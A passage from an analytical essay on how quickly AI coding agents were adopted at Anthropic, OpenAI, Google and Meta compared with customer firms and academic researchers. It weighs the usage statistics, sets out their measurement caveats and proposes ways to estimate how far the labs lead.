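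Microsoft then announced that most of its engineers would lose Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI. A start-up that doesn't sell a competing product would have had less reason to make its engineers switch. The study's researchers also work for Microsoft, so they have some interest in a good result for its tools. They found a larger gain from Copilot CLI than from Claude Code and couldn't explain why.

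### OpenAI's heaviest customers

OpenAI regularly publishes Enterprise Signals (formerly B2B Signals), a series of reports on its business customers. It calls the heaviest users "frontier firms", which is confusing because they need not train any models. The first edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, defines a frontier firm as one at the 95th percentile of usage. These firms sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms and used 3.5 times as many tokens.

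The 16-fold figure may make the difference between the firms look larger than it is. If a typical firm sent one Codex message a week for every ten workers, a frontier firm would send only 1.6 a week per worker. Messages per worker also depend on how many of a firm's staff write code. A software company where half the staff are programmers will send more Codex messages per worker than a supermarket chain, even if their programmers work identically. OpenAI also chose the frontier firms for their heavy use, so they were bound to show higher use than typical firms.

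The August 2026 edition uses different definitions. Each month, OpenAI ranks its customers by tokens generated per active user. Frontier firms are the top 10%, and typical firms are those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January, and 8.3 times as many in June. A change in definition can't explain this growth, though the firms in the top group may have changed from month to month.

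Typical firms used similar numbers of tokens per active user in every industry, including technology. Among information and technology firms, however, the heaviest users generated 11.7 times as many tokens as typical ones. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) adds that the gap appears at companies of all sizes. Working in technology may therefore allow the most committed firms to use AI more heavily, but it doesn't make a firm a heavy user.

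Even these frontier firms used plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools, far less than OpenAI did. Each week, 21% of their active users used plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. If most of OpenAI's lead came from traits it shares with the frontier firms, their figure should have been closer to OpenAI's. But many of these firms aren't young software companies, and OpenAI builds and promotes the plugins, so its own staff would be expected to use them heavily.

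OpenAI also uses these reports to promote its product. In the first edition, it advises firms to measure how deeply they use AI and to delegate more work to agents. In the later one, it offers each customer a comparison with its peers. The token counts may still be accurate, but the promotion is a good reason not to treat heavy use as evidence of a well-run company. OpenAI accepts that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

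### Google and Meta

Google trains frontier models but is an older company with plenty of old code, so it helps separate the effect of a lab's age from the effect of owning a model. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives about 30% for 2025, but that figure dates from the spring.

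Meta has published goals and forecasts for AI's role in its engineering, but no measured share of the work AI does. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected AI to be able to work as a mid-level engineer that year. According to R&D World, he predicted that spring that AI would do "maybe half" of the engineering on Meta's Llama models within a year, but he gave no current figure.

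By early 2026, the Meta division responsible for its main apps had an internal target for 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of the year, People Matters reports. If every engineer wrote the same amount of code, meeting this target would mean AI wrote at least about 49% of it (65% × 75%). Another division aimed for 50–80%, but one of its managers said they weren't tracking it with metrics, according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*. On an earnings call in summer 2026, Zuckerberg said AI was speeding up software development, but the company still didn't quantify the gains, according to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*.

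The table shows these figures beside Anthropic's and DX's. The Anthropic figure for early 2026 comes from Techyes' *Google says 75 percent of all its new code is ai generated* (2026).

| Period | Google | Meta | Anthropic | DX's organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 25% | No figure | Low single digits | No figure |
| Spring 2025 | About 30% | Forecast only | No comparable figure | No figure |
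| Autumn 2025 | 50% | No figure | No comparable figure | 24% |
| Early 2026 | No figure | Target of 50–80% in one division | 70–90% | 34% |
| Spring 2026 | 75% | Target for 65% of engineers to pass 75% | Over 80% | 52% |

The early figures are a poor guide to whether Google or Anthropic adopted AI faster. Google appears to have been well ahead in late 2024, but coding agents were rare then, so its 25% was probably mostly autocomplete. Anthropic counts merged code that it can attribute to Claude, which may leave out suggestions from other tools.

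By spring 2026 the two were only a few points apart, despite Google's size and old code. DX's organisations reached 52% about half a year after Google reached 50%. These figures suggest that being young adds little once a company has its own models, and that companies with their own models lead other engineering teams by roughly half a year. But Google has other advantages, such as its wealth and long experience of building internal tools, so owning a model doesn't explain the whole lead.

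Google's 75% is also weak evidence of how well its engineers use AI. It counts code that AI generates and engineers approve, but not how much they had to fix. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports that some of them find AI bad at coding and think it makes their jobs harder, which fits the earlier accounts of engineers there struggling to adopt it. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the share was no longer relevant and that the company now tracked productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). Google nearly matches Anthropic on this measure, but the measure may miss most of the difference between them.

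### Researchers outside industry

Skilled researchers also work in universities, where they can subscribe to the same public agents without asking a purchasing department. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

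The share among all social scientists may have been lower. Anthropic recruited these respondents for a study that offered access to its paid Claude plan, which probably attracted people curious about AI. But the question covered only agents that run in the terminal, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app.

Being good at research wasn't enough to make someone adopt an agent quickly. Agent use varied by field, from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Junior researchers often do more of the coding and may feel more pressure to publish.

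A study of public code found even less use among scientists. According to a summary of *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang identified 15,933 scientists active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 331 of them (2.1%) had made changes there with Claude Code by February 2026. That figure is close to a minimum, because the method misses private code, other agents and anyone who turned off the label that Claude Code adds to its changes.

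These social scientists are a useful comparison for OpenAI's researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly in January 2026 but every day by mid-August, so the difference between the two groups in early 2026 may have been smaller than the August figure suggests. Nobody has repeated the survey since, so we don't know how many social scientists made the same change over the summer. Even if they didn't, working at a lab would not explain the whole difference, because most social scientists spend less of their time on code and have to find the money for an agent themselves.

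### How much of the gap is left?

A reasonable estimate of the remaining lead among engineers is about half a year. Google's lead over DX's organisations and OpenAI's lead over its customers both suggest roughly that figure, although the first compares different measures and the second leaves out rival tools. Correcting either problem would probably shrink the estimate. The gap for lawyers and other non-technical staff looks at least as large. OpenAI's lawyers barely used Codex in January 2026, and customers' lawyers were still near that level in June.

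A young, well-funded software start-up could be much closer to the labs than these averages suggest. None of the published data isolates such companies, even though they are the best comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI already knows the job titles of many of its customers' staff, so it could compare its own engineers with those at software companies of a similar age and publish the results by month. For a fair comparison, the customers would also have to report how much their engineers used Claude Code and other agents.

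Such a comparison would still combine the effect of early access with the effect of everything else about working at a lab. The companies that got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before its general release, could help to separate the two effects, because they had early access to a frontier model they had not built. If their engineers adopted it as quickly as Anthropic's did, counting from the day each group got access, then most of what labs gain from owning a model comes from having it first. These companies had the model for cybersecurity, though, so the comparison would work only for that kind of task.

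Engineers who change jobs could provide another test. Someone who leaves Anthropic for a start-up keeps their knowledge of Claude but loses access to unreleased models and a generous supply of tokens. If they use agents much less in the new job, the lab's resources probably mattered more than the person's skill. The test would require records from both employers and a fair number of people willing to share them.
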